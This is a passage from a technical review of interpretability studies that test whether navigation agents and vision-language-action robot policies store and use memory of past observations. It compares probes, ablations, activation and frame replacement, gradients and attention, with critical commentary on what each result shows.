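*What do navigation agents learn about their environment?* (Dwivedi, Roig and colleagues, 2022) found a case of this in simulated navigation. It introduced iSEE, a framework for finding which units of a recurrent network carry which concepts. Its agents had to navigate either to a given point, as the blind agents did, or to a named type of object, such as a bowl. They had cameras and a recurrent state of 512 units. A person steered them through rooms along the same routes, deliberately bumping into things and revisiting places, because good agents would otherwise have made too few such mistakes to study.

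Dwivedi and colleagues used gradient boosted trees as their probe to avoid assuming that a concept depends on a weighted sum of units. Gradient boosted trees are small decision trees trained one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it. They can learn, for example, that a place counts as visited when one unit is high and another is low. In the object-finding task, the probe was better at predicting whether an agent had already visited a place when given the units of the most successful trained agent than when given those of a weaker trained agent or two untrained ones.

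To see which units a prediction relied on, they used a method from game theory called the Shapley value. Suppose we reveal the $M$ units to the probe one at a time and note how much its prediction changes when we reveal unit $i$. The unit's value is the average change over all possible orders $R$:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{M!}\sum_R \left[f(P_i^R \cup \{i\}) - f(P_i^R)\right],$$

where $P_i^R$ is the set of units revealed before $i$, and $f$ is the probe's expected prediction given the units revealed so far. This explains the output of the probe, but the agent doesn't use the probe to choose its actions. So the researchers also ran an ablation, in which they held selected units at their average values and let the agent navigate.

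In the point-navigation task, probes could recover whether nearby places were reachable, even from untrained agents. One reason may be the agents' position sensor. If an agent has just moved, the place behind it must be reachable because it was there a moment ago. But removing up to 50 of the units that best predicted reachability had almost no effect on how well the trained agent navigated. The agent may have had the same information in other units, but its navigation didn't depend on the ones the method picked out.

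An ablation that harms performance can also be misleading, because the removed units may matter for a reason other than the one the probe suggests. Removing the 50 units that best predicted the agent's distance from its starting point brought its success rate close to zero. This does not show that the agent navigated by tracking that distance, since six of those units were also among the best predictors of distance to the target, and removing only those six caused a drastic drop in success.

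Removing ten units associated with seeing the target made the object-finding agent's routes much less efficient, and had a larger effect than removing 50 random units. This answers the objection for target visibility, which is a fact about the current image. The researchers did not also remove the units associated with visited places, which would have told us more about memory. So the study shows that a probe could recover some of the agent's past, but not that the agent used it to avoid returning to places it had visited.

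### Giving the memory to a second agent

Besides decoding a map, Wijmans and colleagues tested what a second agent could do with the first agent's memory. After a blind agent had found its way from a starting point to a goal, they copied its final memory into another blind agent of the same design and placed that agent at the start. The second agent reached the goal more efficiently, with an SPL of 85.0% compared with 62.9% for the first. It left out detours and sometimes cut across areas where the first agent had never been. It could also navigate from the goal back to the start about equally well, so the memory was more than a list of moves to repeat.

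The 22-point improvement overstates what the memory contributed, partly because the researchers had to leave out episodes in which the first agent failed and so had no completed journey to pass on. They therefore trained additional second agents for comparison, which started with either an empty memory or the memory of an untrained network led along the same route. The agents with the trained memory scored 13 points higher than both comparison groups in SPL and 4 points higher in success rate. These differences can be attributed to what the first agent had learned to store.

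This is stronger evidence than a decoded map because it comes from behaviour. A decoder only has to match the floor plan, while the second agent has to choose hundreds of actions, each of which affects where it ends up next. The agents being compared differ only in what their memory contains at the start, so if those with the trained memory take shorter routes, the content of that memory must be the reason.

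This experiment still doesn't show that the first agent used the information in its memory. The second agent trained to navigate with inherited memories, so it could have learned to use information that the first agent stored but ignored. The first agent had also finished its journey when its memory was copied, so it never had to act on that final state.

The experiment with the last $k$ observations partly fills the gap by showing that the first agent's own success depended on events hundreds of steps earlier, but it doesn't identify which events. Together, the two experiments make it likely that the agents navigated with something like a map, but they don't explain why an agent turned left at a particular corner.

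### Editing the state of the same agent

A more direct test changes the state of an agent that receives no further training. Jin and Jia (2025) did this in *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments*, using a small agent that navigated 10-by-10 mazes and could see only the squares right around it. Whenever it reached the goal, they returned it to the start but left its 128-unit memory unchanged, so it could find a shorter route on the next attempt. The agent reached the goal in 96% of 10,000 new mazes.

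They first looked for a relationship between the memory and the agent's paths, which they converted into small greyscale images. Their method, canonical correlation analysis, finds a weighted sum of memory units and a weighted sum of pixels that vary together as closely as possible:

$$\rho_1 = \max_{a,b}\ \mathrm{corr}(a^\top h,\ b^\top r).$$

Here $h$ is the memory state and $r$ is the path image. The method then finds further pairs of this kind, and each of the first ten had a correlation above 0.8. The researchers compared these correlations with those from a mostly random network, partly constrained to produce particular actions. Its first few correlations were also strong, but the later ones dropped quickly. Some of the correlation therefore arises simply because the network produces the movements that make up the path.

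Jin and Jia acknowledge that correlation can't show whether the memory drives behaviour, so they edited the memory. They put a state associated with the best route into the agent and counted how many steps the agent needed to settle on a good path. They then randomised either the dimensions (directions in the state) that correlated most with the paths or all the others.

| State given to the agent | Most common time to settle |
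|---|---|
| Its own, unedited | about 250 steps |
| The state for the best route | about 50 steps |
| The same state, with only the path-related dimensions intact | about 50 steps |
| The same state, with the path-related dimensions randomised | about 250 steps |

This comes closer to answering the objection than the transplant between blind agents, because the original policy reads the edited state. It also narrows the effect to the path-related dimensions, since the benefit disappeared only when the researchers randomised those. However, the agent then took 250 steps, the same as the unedited agent, so randomising those dimensions cancelled the advantage of the inserted state but didn't make the agent worse than usual on this measure.

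The paper also says that disturbing these dimensions doubles path lengths and halves success, but it presents numerical results only for the settling times. It describes a control that sets the whole memory to zero, but gives no separate result for it. All the inserted states came from good routes. Inserting a state for a different route would have been more informative, because if the agent had then taken that route, the result would have shown that the memory determines which way the agent goes, not just how quickly it finds a good path.

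### Recurrent memory in current robot policies

All of these agents were small networks in simulated mazes or buildings. Recurrent VLAs are much larger, and their designers have mostly tested whether memory improves performance. One such model, *ReMem-VLA*, is also trained to predict past observations. This training favors keeping visual details in memory, so a probe might well recover them, but that would be little evidence of what the policy uses when it acts.

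*μVLA* (2026) examines its memory more closely. It adds 64 memory tokens, each a long list of numbers, to a pretrained VLA and carries them from one step to the next. In a simulated task called RememberColor5, the robot sees a coloured cube for a few steps, then an empty table, then several cubes, and has to pick the one with the original colour. The best version succeeded in 93% of trials, compared with 9% for a memoryless policy trained on the same ordered data.

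The study tracked how much the memory changed from one step to the next:

$$1 - \cos(M_t, M_{t-1}),$$

where $M_t$ is a token's value at step $t$. The result is zero if the token keeps pointing in the same direction. It rose sharply when the first cube disappeared and again when the choices appeared. While the first cube was visible, attention from the memory tokens also concentrated on it. These measurements show when the memory changed and what it was probably reading. They don't show that it stored the colour, and none of the study's seven diagnostics trains a probe to recover the colour from the tokens.

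Interventions provided better evidence. With the memory frozen after its first update, when the robot had already seen the cube, the success rate was 36%. Replacing the memory with random noise at every step reduced success from 94% to 9%, the same rate as for the policy without memory. According to *μVLA*, the effect of noise confirms that the policy reads its memory.

Noise erases what the robot remembers, but it also disrupts the robot's ability to act. In another of the tasks, TakeItBack, noise lowered success from 99% to 21%, and setting the memory to zero lowered it to 0%, while the policy without memory reached 87%. If these interventions had only removed information about the past, the robot should have done about as well as the policy without memory. It did much worse, probably because it had never encountered such memory values during training. A large drop in success can therefore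 show that a policy depends on its memory without showing which remembered fact it needed.

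## How vision-language-action models store and use past frames

Many VLAs have no recurrent memory but receive one or more earlier camera frames along with the current one. According to *Efficient Long-Horizon Vision-Language-Action Models via Static-Dynamic Disentanglement* (2026), most of them have only indirect or compressed access to these frames. Some blend earlier images into the current one patch by patch. TraceVLA draws the paths of moving points over the current image. In MemoryVLA, the large pretrained part of the model processes one frame at a time, then a small module combines the results.

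Liao and Cao (2026), in *Present but Not Remembered*, asked what existing policies do with an earlier frame. They kept the trained weights frozen and ran the policies in open loop, so a policy produced an action chunk for each pair of images but no robot carried it out. They could therefore repeat exactly the same input while changing one layer of the network at a time.

Liao and Cao's main policy was Octo-Small, which has 27 million parameters and receives the previous frame and the current one. They compared it with Octo-Base, a 93-million-parameter version, and with CronusVLA, a policy of a different design that has about half a billion parameters and compresses each past frame into a list of 896 numbers. The test set was 250 pairs of frames with their instructions from BridgeData V2, a large collection of recorded robot manipulation. They fixed this set before the analysis so that they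 could not pick convenient examples later.

### What the network keeps of the previous frame

Octo-Small cuts the previous image into 256 patches and represents each one as a token. Each of the network's 12 layers, numbered 0 to 11, then rewrites the numbers in these tokens. Call the numbers at layer $\ell$ the history activations, $\phi^{(\ell)}$. The first measure, $A_1$, indicates how well a linear probe $g_\ell$ can reconstruct the previous frame $s_{t-1}$ from them:

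$$A_1(\ell) = R^2\big(g_\ell(\phi^{(\ell)}),\, s_{t-1}\big).$$

$R^2$ is the share of the variation in the target that the probe predicts on examples it was not trained on. A value of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the probe does no better than always guessing the average. For Octo-Small, $A_1$ rose from 0.02 at layer 0 to a peak of 0.40 at layer 4 and was still 0.31 at the last layer.

This could simply be because successive frames look alike. A comparison probe that used only the current frame predicted the previous one almost as well, with an $R^2$ at most 0.025 lower. The second measure, $A_4$, therefore removes the overlap. The researchers predicted the previous frame from the current one, subtracted this prediction $\hat{s}_{t-1|t}$ from the actual previous frame, and trained the probe to predict only the remainder:

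$$A_4(\ell) = R^2\big(g_\ell(\phi^{(\ell)}),\, s_{t-1} - \hat{s}_{t-1|t}\big).$$

If a block was on tray A in the previous frame and is gone in the current one, its old position belongs to this remainder. For the Octo policies, Liao and Cao tried 81 combinations of layer, target and probe settings to get the highest $A_4$ they could.

| Policy | $A_1$ (previous frame) | $A_4$ (only what the current frame lacks) |
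|---|---|---|
| Octo-Small | 0.389 | 0.019 |
| Octo-Base | 0.362 | 0.015 |
| CronusVLA | 0.142 | −0.011 |

Liao and Cao conclude that the stored history almost entirely duplicates the present, and estimate that the unique part is about 5% of what the probe can decode from Octo-Small. That percentage is rough because the values of $A_4$ and $A_1$ come from different probe settings. In the setting with the highest $A_4$, $A_1$ was only 0.248, which would make the ratio about 8%, still a small share. The two measures are also shares of different quantities, and Liao and Cao call the ratio a heuristic.

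It is less clear that a low $A_4$ means the information is absent. The probe's score dropped to about zero with shuffled labels, but this control can't show that the probe would have found unique information if it existed. Even the best probe missed about 60% of the variation in the previous frame, and the missing part could easily include a small detail such as one block's former position. Testing the same probe on a policy known to remember something no longer visible would help settle this.

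### Replacing the previous frame

To test whether the previous frame affects the action, Liao and Cao used donor replacement. They ran the policy on a pair of frames $x$, overwrote the history activations at one layer with those from another episode $d$, and left the current frame alone. The raw effect is the distance between the resulting action and the original one:

$$C_\ell^{\text{raw}}(x,d) = \big\|a(\text{patch}_\ell(x;d)) - a(x)\big\|.$$

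Because Octo-Small, like Mem-0, starts each movement from random noise, replacing the activations with an identical copy of themselves still gave a distance of about 0.15. The researchers subtracted this noise floor to get the corrected effect:

$$C_\ell = C_\ell^{\text{raw}}(x,d) - C_\ell^{\text{raw}}(x,x).$$

They measured the corrected effect in a clean condition, with both frames visible, and in an occluded condition, with the current frame entirely black. The difference between the two is the deploy gap:

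$$\Delta_\ell = C_\ell^{\text{occluded}} - C_\ell^{\text{clean}}.$$

A positive gap means that the action depends more on the previous frame when the policy cannot see the present.

As a cross-check, they used attention knockout. Octo's readout tokens gather information from the images and pass it to the part of the model that generates the movement. Attention knockout leaves the history tokens unchanged but prevents the readout tokens from attending to them at one layer. The table gives the results for Octo-Small.

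| Layer | $A_1$ | Replacement effect, clean | Replacement effect, occluded | Deploy gap | Gap with attention knockout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.022 | 0.356 | 0.481 | +0.125 | +0.323 |
| 2 | 0.365 | 0.271 | 0.361 | +0.090 | +0.313 |
| 4 | 0.398 | 0.087 | 0.141 | +0.054 | +0.137 |
| 6 | 0.367 | 0.045 | 0.040 | −0.005 | +0.045 |
| 8 | 0.332 | 0.019 | 0.027 | +0.008 | +0.053 |

The deploy gap was clearly above zero up to layer 4 and indistinguishable from zero from layer 6 on, although the previous frame remained about as decodable as before. In a separate run with 160 pairs, blacking out the current frame gave a gap of +0.043 at layer 4. Hiding parts of it gave gaps of +0.015 and +0.019, and blurring it gave −0.010. None of the last three gaps differed significantly from zero, but the intervals for the partly hidden images extended to about +0.04, so hiding parts of the frame could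 still increase the gap modestly.

The previous frame clearly can affect the action even when the policy can see the current frame. In the clean condition, replacing the history at layer 0 changed the action by 0.356, more than twice the noise floor. Blacking out the current frame increased that change by only about a third. Part of the effect may be disruption, since the donor frame shows a different scene. Even so, the result contradicts a literal reading of Liao and Cao's conclusion that the policy uses history to choose its action only when the current frame is unavailable. The deploy gap measures only how much more the previous frame matters when the current one is missing.

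The cutoff at layer 6 shows roughly where the network finishes reading the previous frame, but information it read earlier may still affect the action. By layer 6, that information may already have passed into the readout tokens or the current frame's tokens, and overwriting the history tokens would not remove it from there.

Attention knockout supports this cutoff, since its gap drops sharply between layers 4 and 6, but the gap stays slightly above zero all the way to the last layer. Liao and Cao consider this a normal result of removing any input when the current frame is black. However, their noise correction may also hide small effects. Suppose a real shift of 0.05 points in a direction unrelated to random variation of 0.15. The combined distance is

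$$\sqrt{0.15^2 + 0.05^2} \approx 0.158,$$

so subtracting the noise floor leaves only 0.008 of the original 0.05.

### Opposite reactions to a missing image

CronusVLA showed the opposite pattern to Octo when given the black frame. Replacing its history had a smaller effect in the occluded condition (0.036) than in the clean one (0.050), averaged over three runs of 80 pairs. Liao and Cao call this standing use, because the history is a routine input, and call Octo's pattern fallback use. The two models carry history too differently to compare the sizes of the effects, but the directions are comparable. Since $A_4$ was close to zero for both, probing alone would not have revealed the difference.

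The researchers then tested whether they could steer a policy by giving it a chosen past. For Octo-Small, they injected history activations at layer 4. They first blacked out the current frame and injected the clean history from the same pair, but this did not return the action to normal. The test was weak because the previous frame had never been hidden, so the network already had that history.

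A more informative test used situations where the current frame was clear but ambiguous, as in the perceptual aliasing of the tray task. Injecting the history from the matching situation did not switch the action to the one that went with that history, and an unrelated history changed the action just as much. In another test, a probe identified each token's time step with perfect accuracy, but pushing the current frame's tokens in the probe's direction did not make the policy rely on history any more than a random push of the same size did.

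With CronusVLA, the donor's history did move the action towards the donor's own action, by 0.167 more than a random history did. The action also drifted by a large amount unrelated to the donor. Liao and Cao infer that injected history can steer a policy with standing use, whereas its content doesn't affect a policy with fallback use. This contrast is probably too sharp, because in another of their tests a donor's history also moved Octo-Small's action slightly towards the donor's, by 0.069. The two figures come from different comparisons, so they don't show how much more steerable CronusVLA is. Nothing in the test made the donor's action correct for the new scene, so moving towards it doesn't show that a policy chose the warranted action.

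### How far these results apply

In these policies' training demonstrations, the current frame nearly always determines the expert's action. Liao and Cao suggest that this causes the redundancy, because training doesn't reward a policy for storing past information that is missing from the current frame. They searched their 250 pairs for natural cases in which an object disappeared from view or the image went dark, and found at most three. Their results therefore describe policies that had little need for memory. A policy trained on tasks that require memory can behave differently. In *SimpleMemVLA* (2026), hiding one completed pick-and-place event lowered the policy's count by exactly one.

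Another factor is that the two-frame window reaches back only one step, when the scene looked almost the same. The robot in the tray task has to remember a frame from before it moved the block. A window that reached further back would contain more information missing from the current frame, so $A_4$ could be higher for the same network.

Another limitation is that the probe has to reconstruct the previous image with a linear formula, so $A_4$ would miss more abstract information, such as how far the task has progressed. Liao and Cao acknowledge this and reply that donor replacement doesn't depend on what a probe can decode. That is true, but the replacement tests mostly measured how much the action changed, which doesn't show what information changed it.

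The policies are also small compared with many current VLAs, which have billions of parameters. After adjusting for its design, Liao and Cao found that Octo-Base relied on history about 31% as much as Octo-Small, and they suggest that larger policies may rely on it even less. Two sizes of one model are weak evidence for such a trend. Liao and Cao looked for a third family of policies to test, but found none that was public, used several frames and ran on a consumer graphics card.

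Liao and Cao advise designers to add information that only the past contains, rather than just more history. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey of how researchers design and train these policies, similarly recommends adding history only when a task needs it, because long histories slow the policy down and can lead it to rely on cues that don't cause the correct action. This fits the evidence on copycat policies, but Liao and Cao didn't train a policy to test whether their advice improves performance.

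### Interventions at a single moment

Most experiments on the inner workings of VLAs concern the current image and the instruction, with no past frame involved. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, studied five VLAs and, for comparison, a smaller policy that takes no instructions. They recorded a policy's activations during task A. Then they wrote these into the same policy, step by step, while it faced scene B and had instructions for task B:

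$$H_t^{B,(\ell)} \leftarrow H_t^{A,(\ell)}.$$

Over 1,968 episodes with the VLA π0.5, the robot's movement followed task A 99.6% of the time, and the robot completed task B in 2.6% of episodes. With the VLAs SmolVLA and GR00T N1.5, the movement followed task A 52.1% and 57.0% of the time, respectively. These rates exclude steps at which the action resembled both tasks about equally.

Grant and colleagues repeated the experiment on a physical arm with two tasks, stacking blocks and putting a soft toy in a bowl. When the instruction was about the toy, injecting the block-stacking activations made the arm stack blocks in all 26 trials. When the instruction was to stack blocks, injecting the toy activations made it put the toy in the bowl in 18 of 26 trials. When they moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres, the arm still went to the position from the recording in all 50 trials. They conclude that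 the activations contain a movement tied to fixed coordinates, not a general idea of the task.

However, they injected the activations into the last two of the 18 layers that generate π0.5's movements, at all 50 positions of the action chunk. That leaves the model very little computation in which to correct the movement for the new scene, so the arm would probably have repeated the movement whatever its original cause. Similarly, in studies of memory, replacing activations close to the output can transfer an action from one episode to another without showing which remembered fact led to it.

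Grant and colleagues also found that instructions, like history, can be decodable yet have little effect. A probe could identify the type of instruction with over 99% accuracy, but when they told π0.5 *not* to do a task, it did the task anyway in 96.7% of 30 trials. The instruction mattered more when the scene was ambiguous. With an empty instruction, success fell from 92.6% to 5.8% on tasks with ambiguous scenes, and from 91.0% to 31.6% on tasks where the scene gave clear cues to the goal. If memory works the same way, a test in which the current image already determines the action could make a useful memory look irrelevant.

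A gentler intervention changes only a few neurons. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, used the fact that certain layers compute a weighted sum,

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = \sum_i f_i(x)\, w_i,$$

where $f_i(x)$ is how active neuron $i$ is for input $x$, and $w_i$ is a fixed vector that the neuron adds to the result. By checking which words each vector makes more likely, they found groups of neurons associated with words such as "slow" or "up". They then held the activity of one group at a chosen value while the policy was running.

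In simulation, activating "fast" neurons in the policy OpenVLA produced movements 27.7% larger on average than activating "slow" ones. On a physical arm running another policy, π0-FAST, activating "low" neurons produced the lowest paths, and activating "slow" neurons produced the slowest predicted movements. Activating "high" or "fast" neurons made little difference on the arm. For the speed comparison, the robot executed only the unsteered actions, and the researchers recorded what each steered version would have done next. These results are causal evidence about speed and height, which an experimenter can adjust in any situation. A neuron that stores a memory, such as "the block came from tray A", would need a stricter test, because changing it should redirect the arm only when the robot has to return the block.

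### Estimating influence from gradients

Interventions take a lot of computation because each change requires running the policy again. A gradient measures how much the output would respond to a very small change in each input, and researchers can compute it for all inputs at once. *MAEA* (Jain, Tamarapalli et al., 2023), an early use of gradients to study embodied agents, compared the influence of the current image, the instruction and the previous action, which is a very short form of history. It studied four policies trained on ALFRED, a set of simulated household tasks.

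The method multiplies each internal feature $x_i$ by the gradient of the policy's preferred action $f$:

$$\alpha_i = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\, x_i.$$

For each type of input, it then takes the square root of the sum of the squared values, and it converts the three results into percentages. By this measure, the policy ET depended mostly on vision, while MOCA relied slightly more on language.

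Jain and colleagues also applied the method to untrained versions of the four policies, and in two of them, including MOCA, the previous action already had the largest share. A high share can therefore come from the network's design. The researchers acknowledge that the percentages also depend on how one combines the features. A trained policy with a high share for the previous action may be using its history well or just repeating that action.

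There is a more basic reason why gradients don't establish a cause. Suppose two remembered frames both show the block on tray A, each contributes evidence $x_1 = x_2 = 1$, and the policy's preference for A is

$$y = \min(1,\, x_1 + x_2).$$

A small change in either frame leaves $y$ at 1, so both gradients are zero and the method assigns no influence to either frame. But removing both frames would reduce $y$ to 0.

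Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, checked gradient estimates against actual replacements in π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. They altered instructions, for example by changing "left" to "right", and ran the policy on the altered version. At one layer, they then put back the activations from the original instruction and measured how this changed the policy's training error $\mathcal{M}$. The gradient method, called attribution patching, estimates the same effect without the extra run:

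$$\mathrm{AP}(\ell) \approx (a_\ell^{\text{clean}} - a_\ell^{\text{corrupt}})^\top \nabla_{a_\ell^{\text{corrupt}}} \mathcal{M}.$$

For GR00T N1.7, the gradient estimates closely matched the effects of actual replacements, with a correlation of 0.946. For π0.5, the correlation was 0.089, or almost none. When the researchers reversed directions in π0.5's instructions, the gradient method predicted the largest positive effect of any alteration, but the actual effect was negative. So anyone who uses gradients to estimate the influence of past frames needs to check the estimates against real replacements in the same policy.

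Reversed directions also had some of the largest estimated effects in GR00T N1.7, although they barely changed the overall pattern of its internal representations. A small difference inside a network can therefore greatly affect the action, which is another reason not to infer from a low $A_4$ that history is unimportant. Wulff and Cangelosi compared every output with the original demonstration, so their results show that the instruction influenced the action but not that the policy understood the instruction.

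### What attention weights leave out

Attention weights are even cheaper, because the policy computes them anyway. An attention layer combines information from several tokens:

$$o = \sum_j \alpha_j v_j,$$

where $v_j$ is the information taken from token $j$, and the weights $\alpha_j$ add up to 1. A past frame can have a large weight even if its $v_j$ contains nothing about the tray, and later layers can ignore whatever the frame contributed.

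Researchers sometimes draw stronger conclusions from these weights than the weights support. *WorldGuide* (2026) says that its maps, in which the background receives little attention, demonstrate that the policy has "strong immunity to visual distractor noise". Showing that would require adding distractors and checking whether the actions change.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Interpretability*, did something close to this with π0.5. They blurred random sets of image patches, measured how much the action changed, and scored each patch by the changes that occurred when it was blurred. To compare this score with attention, they altered irrelevant parts of the image in three ways and checked how well changes in each measure tracked changes in the action. The correlations were 0.64 to 0.78 for their score and 0.49 to 0.64 for attention. Their score had an advantage in this comparison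 because it is calculated from changes in the action. Computing it took 5.18 seconds, about 65 times as long as running the policy once.

Attention still helped suggest where to look. *VLA-Trace* (2026) uses black or a mosaic to cover the regions that attention highlights, then runs the policy to see whether it needs them. These studies all deal with the current image, but the same approach would work for a remembered one, such as the frame on which attention peaked in Gao and colleagues' Match Color task.

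## Removing or replacing parts of a robot's history

To find out whether a robot went to tray A because an earlier frame showed the block there, a researcher can change that frame and run the policy again. The current input, the trained weights and the random seed all stay the same. If $x$ is the current input, $H$ the recorded history, $H'$ the edited history and $\varepsilon$ the starting noise, the experiment compares two actions:

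$$a = \pi(x, H, \varepsilon) \quad \text{and} \quad a' = \pi(x, H', \varepsilon).$$

Any difference between a policy's actions with the original and edited histories must come from the edit, but an edit changes more than the fact of interest. For example, covering frames with grey hides a block but also leaves a grey gap in the video, which could itself affect the policy. Each edit therefore needs a control that alters the video in a similar way but leaves the relevant fact intact.

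| Edit to the history | Result if the policy uses the tray frames | Explanation that the control rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Mask the frames that show the block on tray A | It loses its basis for choosing A | |
| Control: mask as many irrelevant frames | It still goes to A | Any gap in the video changes the choice |
| Insert donor frames that show the block on tray B | It goes to B | |
| Control: insert donor frames that also show tray A | It still goes to A | Any foreign frames or abrupt cuts change the choice |

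Inserting frames of tray B is more informative than masking because a policy that uses those frames should go to B. After masking, a policy may still go to A by luck or because it favours A.

### From a minute of video to one sentence

*SimpleMemVLA* describes edits of all these kinds. Its policy keeps up to 60 seconds of video from the robot's head camera, at two frames per second, and gives the frames, with a written timestamp, to a pretrained vision-language model. This takes about 5,600 of the 262,000 tokens the model can accept. The researchers keep the whole minute so that the system doesn't have to choose in advance what to remember.

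From this video, the current wrist-camera images and the instruction, the model generates one sentence describing the current subtask. A separate action head then produces the movement. It receives no video, only the robot's current body position and two lists of numbers for each token $g_i$ of the sentence, fused into one:

$$e(g_i) \oplus h(g_i).$$

The token embedding, $e(g_i)$, is the same whatever the video shows. The hidden state, $h(g_i)$, is what the network has computed at that token after processing the video. The remembered video can affect the movement only through this short sequence.

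### Editing the video

The researchers made their edits in simulation. In a task called Cover Blocks, the robot puts identical covers over a red, a green and a blue block, then has to uncover them in that order. When the researchers masked the part of the video where the robot covered the red block, the policy chose the wrong cover. Masking an irrelevant part did not change the policy's choice. Masking the colour cue in RememberColor also made the policy pick the wrong colour.

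In the counting test mentioned earlier, the robot had to repeat a pick-and-place movement a set number of times. Masking one completed repetition changed the generated sentence from "the fourth time" to "the third time", and the robot made one pick too many. Masking a similar stretch of video without a repetition didn't change the count. The error of exactly one suggests a miscount rather than a general malfunction.

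In the donor test in Cover Blocks, the researchers inserted frames from another run in which the red block went under a different cover. The policy then chose the cover shown in those frames. Frames from a run with the red block under the same cover made no difference. In RememberColor, replacing a magenta cue with a red one made the robot grasp the red block. In a task where the robot imitates a demonstration, the robot moved right when a demonstration that began with a move to the right replaced one that began with a forward move.

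These results are individual cases. The paper gives no success rates or numbers of trials for the edits, so we don't know whether the policy follows donor frames nearly always or only somewhat more often than not. The paper also doesn't list the action head's random starting noise among the things held fixed. Repeated runs with the unedited video would show how often the choice changes without an edit.

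Other tests removed the same kind of information throughout a task. In Cover Blocks, the robot had covered the relevant block about 25 seconds before it needed the information. The policy could do the task with a 30-second history but failed with a 15-second one. In a task that required counting button presses, performance fell gradually as shorter histories left out more presses. Shuffling the frames made the policy fail both tasks, while setting all timestamps to zero harmed only its performance on the counting task. The policy therefore needs the order of events for both tasks, but needs timestamps mainly for counting.

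### When the sentence leaves out the target

The researchers tested whether the generated sentence determines the robot's movement, as a person reading it might assume, by changing the embeddings and the hidden states separately. The robot mostly kept its original choice when the action head received the embeddings for a different target, but it switched to the new target when the action head received that target's hidden states.

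They also deleted the word that named the target, so the visible sentence was identical at every decision, but the robot still uncovered the blocks in the right order and pressed the button the right number of times. Reusing hidden states from even one decision earlier sharply reduced success, so the network has to compute them again for each decision.

The sentence can therefore omit the fact that determines the movement. It may still be accurate in ordinary use, because the same network produces the words and the hidden states from the same video. But these tests show that the robot can act correctly without a correct sentence, even when the sentence names the wrong target.

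Swapping hidden states doesn't show where in the past the information came from. The action head reads these states directly, so they can already contain a decision, much like the activations that Grant and colleagues injected near the output. The video edits link the information to a past event because they change that event in the input and the network then computes the consequences.

### Results on a physical arm

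The researchers also trained *SimpleMemVLA* for two tasks on a physical two-armed robot. In the tray task, with mats instead of trays, the robot succeeded in 28 of 40 trials (70%) over four starting positions. A robot that guessed among the four mats but never dropped the block would succeed about a quarter of the time. In Cover Blocks, the trained robot succeeded in 35 of 60 trials (58.3%) over six colour arrangements.

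The policy succeeded in 4 to 9 of 10 trials depending on the starting position, and in 3 to 8 of 10 depending on the colour arrangement. Ten trials each are too few to tell whether the policy remembers some arrangements worse than others. The researchers observed that most failures came from poor execution, such as missed grasps, and that the policy could still identify the correct covers after a missed grasp. But they didn't count wrong choices separately, so the results don't show how much of the mat task's 30% failure rate came from memory and how much from movement.

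*ActMem* (2026), from a competing group, tested *SimpleMemVLA* on four other physical tasks, including finding scissors that are no longer visible and counting how many tissues the robot has pulled from a box. SimpleMemVLA's average success rate was 58.8%, similar to the previous overall figure, compared with 68.8% for ActMem's own policy. Both rates are again for whole tasks.

### Scoring the choice separately from the movement

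In *Chameleon*, Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) designed a physical test that separates the two. Their Camo-Dataset has three tasks for a robot arm. In the first, a person handles one of three similar plates, and the robot must later clean that plate. The second is a shell game with three cups. In the third, the robot adds seasonings in a three-step sequence, and the scene looks much the same after each step.

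Let $M$ mean that the robot completes a valid manipulation, whichever object it chooses, and $D$ that it makes the choice its history calls for. The researchers report

$$\text{manipulation rate} = P(M), \quad \text{decision rate} = P(D \mid M), \quad \text{success rate} = P(M \cap D).$$

A robot that neatly cleans the wrong plate counts as a success on the first measure and a failure on the other two. Two people scored the runs independently. The training demonstrations contained each possible answer equally often, so a policy couldn't do well by learning which plate was usually correct.

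Chameleon, a policy with about 67 million trainable parameters, averaged a decision rate of 80.8% and a success rate of 71.3%. Diffusion Policy, a standard policy the researchers trained for comparison, averaged 22.5% and 21.3%. Each policy had 36 attempts per task, so the counts can be calculated from the percentages. The table gives correct choices out of completed manipulations.

| Policy | Plates | Shell game | Seasonings |
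|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon | 31 of 34 | 31 of 36 | 15 of 23 |
| Chameleon without memory | 8 of 30 | 11 of 32 | 0 of 8 |
| Chameleon with an ordinary recurrent memory | 8 of 29 | 9 of 30 | 7 of 14 |
| Chameleon without its learned memory query | 11 of 27 | 11 of 24 | 6 of 10 |
| Diffusion Policy | 11 of 33 | 12 of 35 | 0 of 5 |
| Expected from guessing | 1 in 3 | 1 in 3 | 1 in 27 |

The results are clear for plates and cups, where policies without memory chose correctly about as often as they would by guessing, while Chameleon was right in 62 of 70 completed manipulations. The seasoning results are much less certain. Without its memory query, Chameleon had a decision rate of 60%, close to the full policy's 65%, but it completed only ten of the 36 attempts. Decision rates count only completed manipulations, so the rates for two policies can come from quite different sets of attempts. Diffusion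 Policy's zero is based on only five runs.

### Replacing a trace in Chameleon's memory

Chameleon keeps a bank of traces, which are lists of numbers that it updates as the episode proceeds. It divides each of two camera images into 36 patches and keeps one trace per patch, plus one for the robot's body and one for the instruction. To make a decision, it forms a query $u_t$ from the body position, the instruction and the current scene. In simplified form, it then reads a weighted sum of the traces $e_{t,i}$:

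$$r_t = \sum_i \alpha_i(u_t)\, e_{t,i}.$$

The weights $\alpha_i$ depend on how well each trace matches the query. The result feeds into a working state that the policy uses to generate the next movements.

Guo and colleagues edited the traces at decision points in the seasoning task while keeping the query fixed. They then checked whether the chosen step matched the one the relevant trace implied.

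| Intervention | What changes in the trace bank | Choices that match |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Nothing | 93% |
| Swap | A trace from an episode with a different history replaces the relevant one | 87% |
| Mask+ | The relevant trace is removed | 40% |
| Mask− | Irrelevant traces are removed | 90% |

In the Swap condition, a match means that the policy followed the inserted trace instead of what had happened. Disruption doesn't easily explain this, because it would cause errors without steering the policy to the step that the donor's history implies. The 40% in the Mask+ condition is close to the one in three expected if the policy guesses among three possible steps. Unlike *SimpleMemVLA*, which describes cases without rates, this paper gives rates, but it doesn't state how many decisions they cover or report a swap with a trace from an episode with the same history.

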